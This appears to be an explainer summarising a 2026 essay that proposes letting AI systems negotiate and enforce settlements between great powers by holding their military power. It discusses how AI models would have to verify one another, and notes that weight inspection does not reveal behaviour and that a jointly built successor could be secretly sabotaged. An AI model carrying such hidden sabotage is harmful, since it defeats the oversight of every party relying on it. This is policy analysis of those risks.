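### Letting AI enforce the deal

Great powers have no authority above them to enforce their promises. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay from July 2026, suggests that AI could become such an authority, though it calls the argument speculative. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. The essay credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

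It predicts that lasting competition for control of the future could end either with one country outgrowing all the others or with a negotiated settlement. If no country was sure of winning, all of them could gain by having their AI systems negotiate one. The countries would hand their military power to an AI that followed agreed rules and could not later abandon them. The American states set a partial precedent when they gave control of military force to a federal government, as did the members of the European Union when they gave up some of their sovereignty.

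The proposal addresses both problems Patell and Guest raise. No country could break the deal, however much it stood to gain or whoever came to power there, because none would control the weapons.

For this to work, the AI systems must be able to construct the deal and people must trust them to carry it out. The essay describes several ways in which the first condition could fail:

- A country may have bound itself in advance never to let its AI bargain.
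- The parties may value each other's losses for their own sake. War then has no cost that both sides want to avoid, so there is nothing to bargain over.
- The AI systems may be unable to verify one another. Inspecting a model's weights does not show how it will behave, someone could secretly sabotage a jointly built successor, and any tool for checking would itself need checking.

The essay's answer to the last problem is that verification does not have to be perfect. Advanced AI systems could train a successor together or hold its weights jointly, and countries would accept some remaining risk if the alternative was worse. This agrees with the earlier result that a promise needs less trust when the war it replaces would be more destructive. The essay also predicts that trust will grow as leaders come to depend on AI to run their armies and economies.

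Timing is a more serious difficulty. Countries would need the deal before anyone gained a decisive advantage, but AI good enough to enforce it may arrive only through the recursive self-improvement they fear. The essay accepts that one country might win in the meantime and that faster change usually makes commitment problems worse, but expresses the hope that higher stakes will also increase the pressure to negotiate. A reader objected that countries might instead find the risk of losing intolerable and fight. The outcome depends on whether AI can be trusted to enforce a deal before it gives one country a decisive advantage.

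Handing over the weapons would also be dangerous, because whoever did so last would briefly be the strongest. The essay suggests that agreements could begin small and grow, which would limit what anyone could gain by stopping halfway. But the balance of power during the negotiations would determine each country's share, perhaps permanently. Political leaders could use the settlement to take everything from everyone else. A country that expected such a deal would want to be as strong as possible before talks began, so the prospect of permanent peace could give it another reason to race or to sabotage its rival first.
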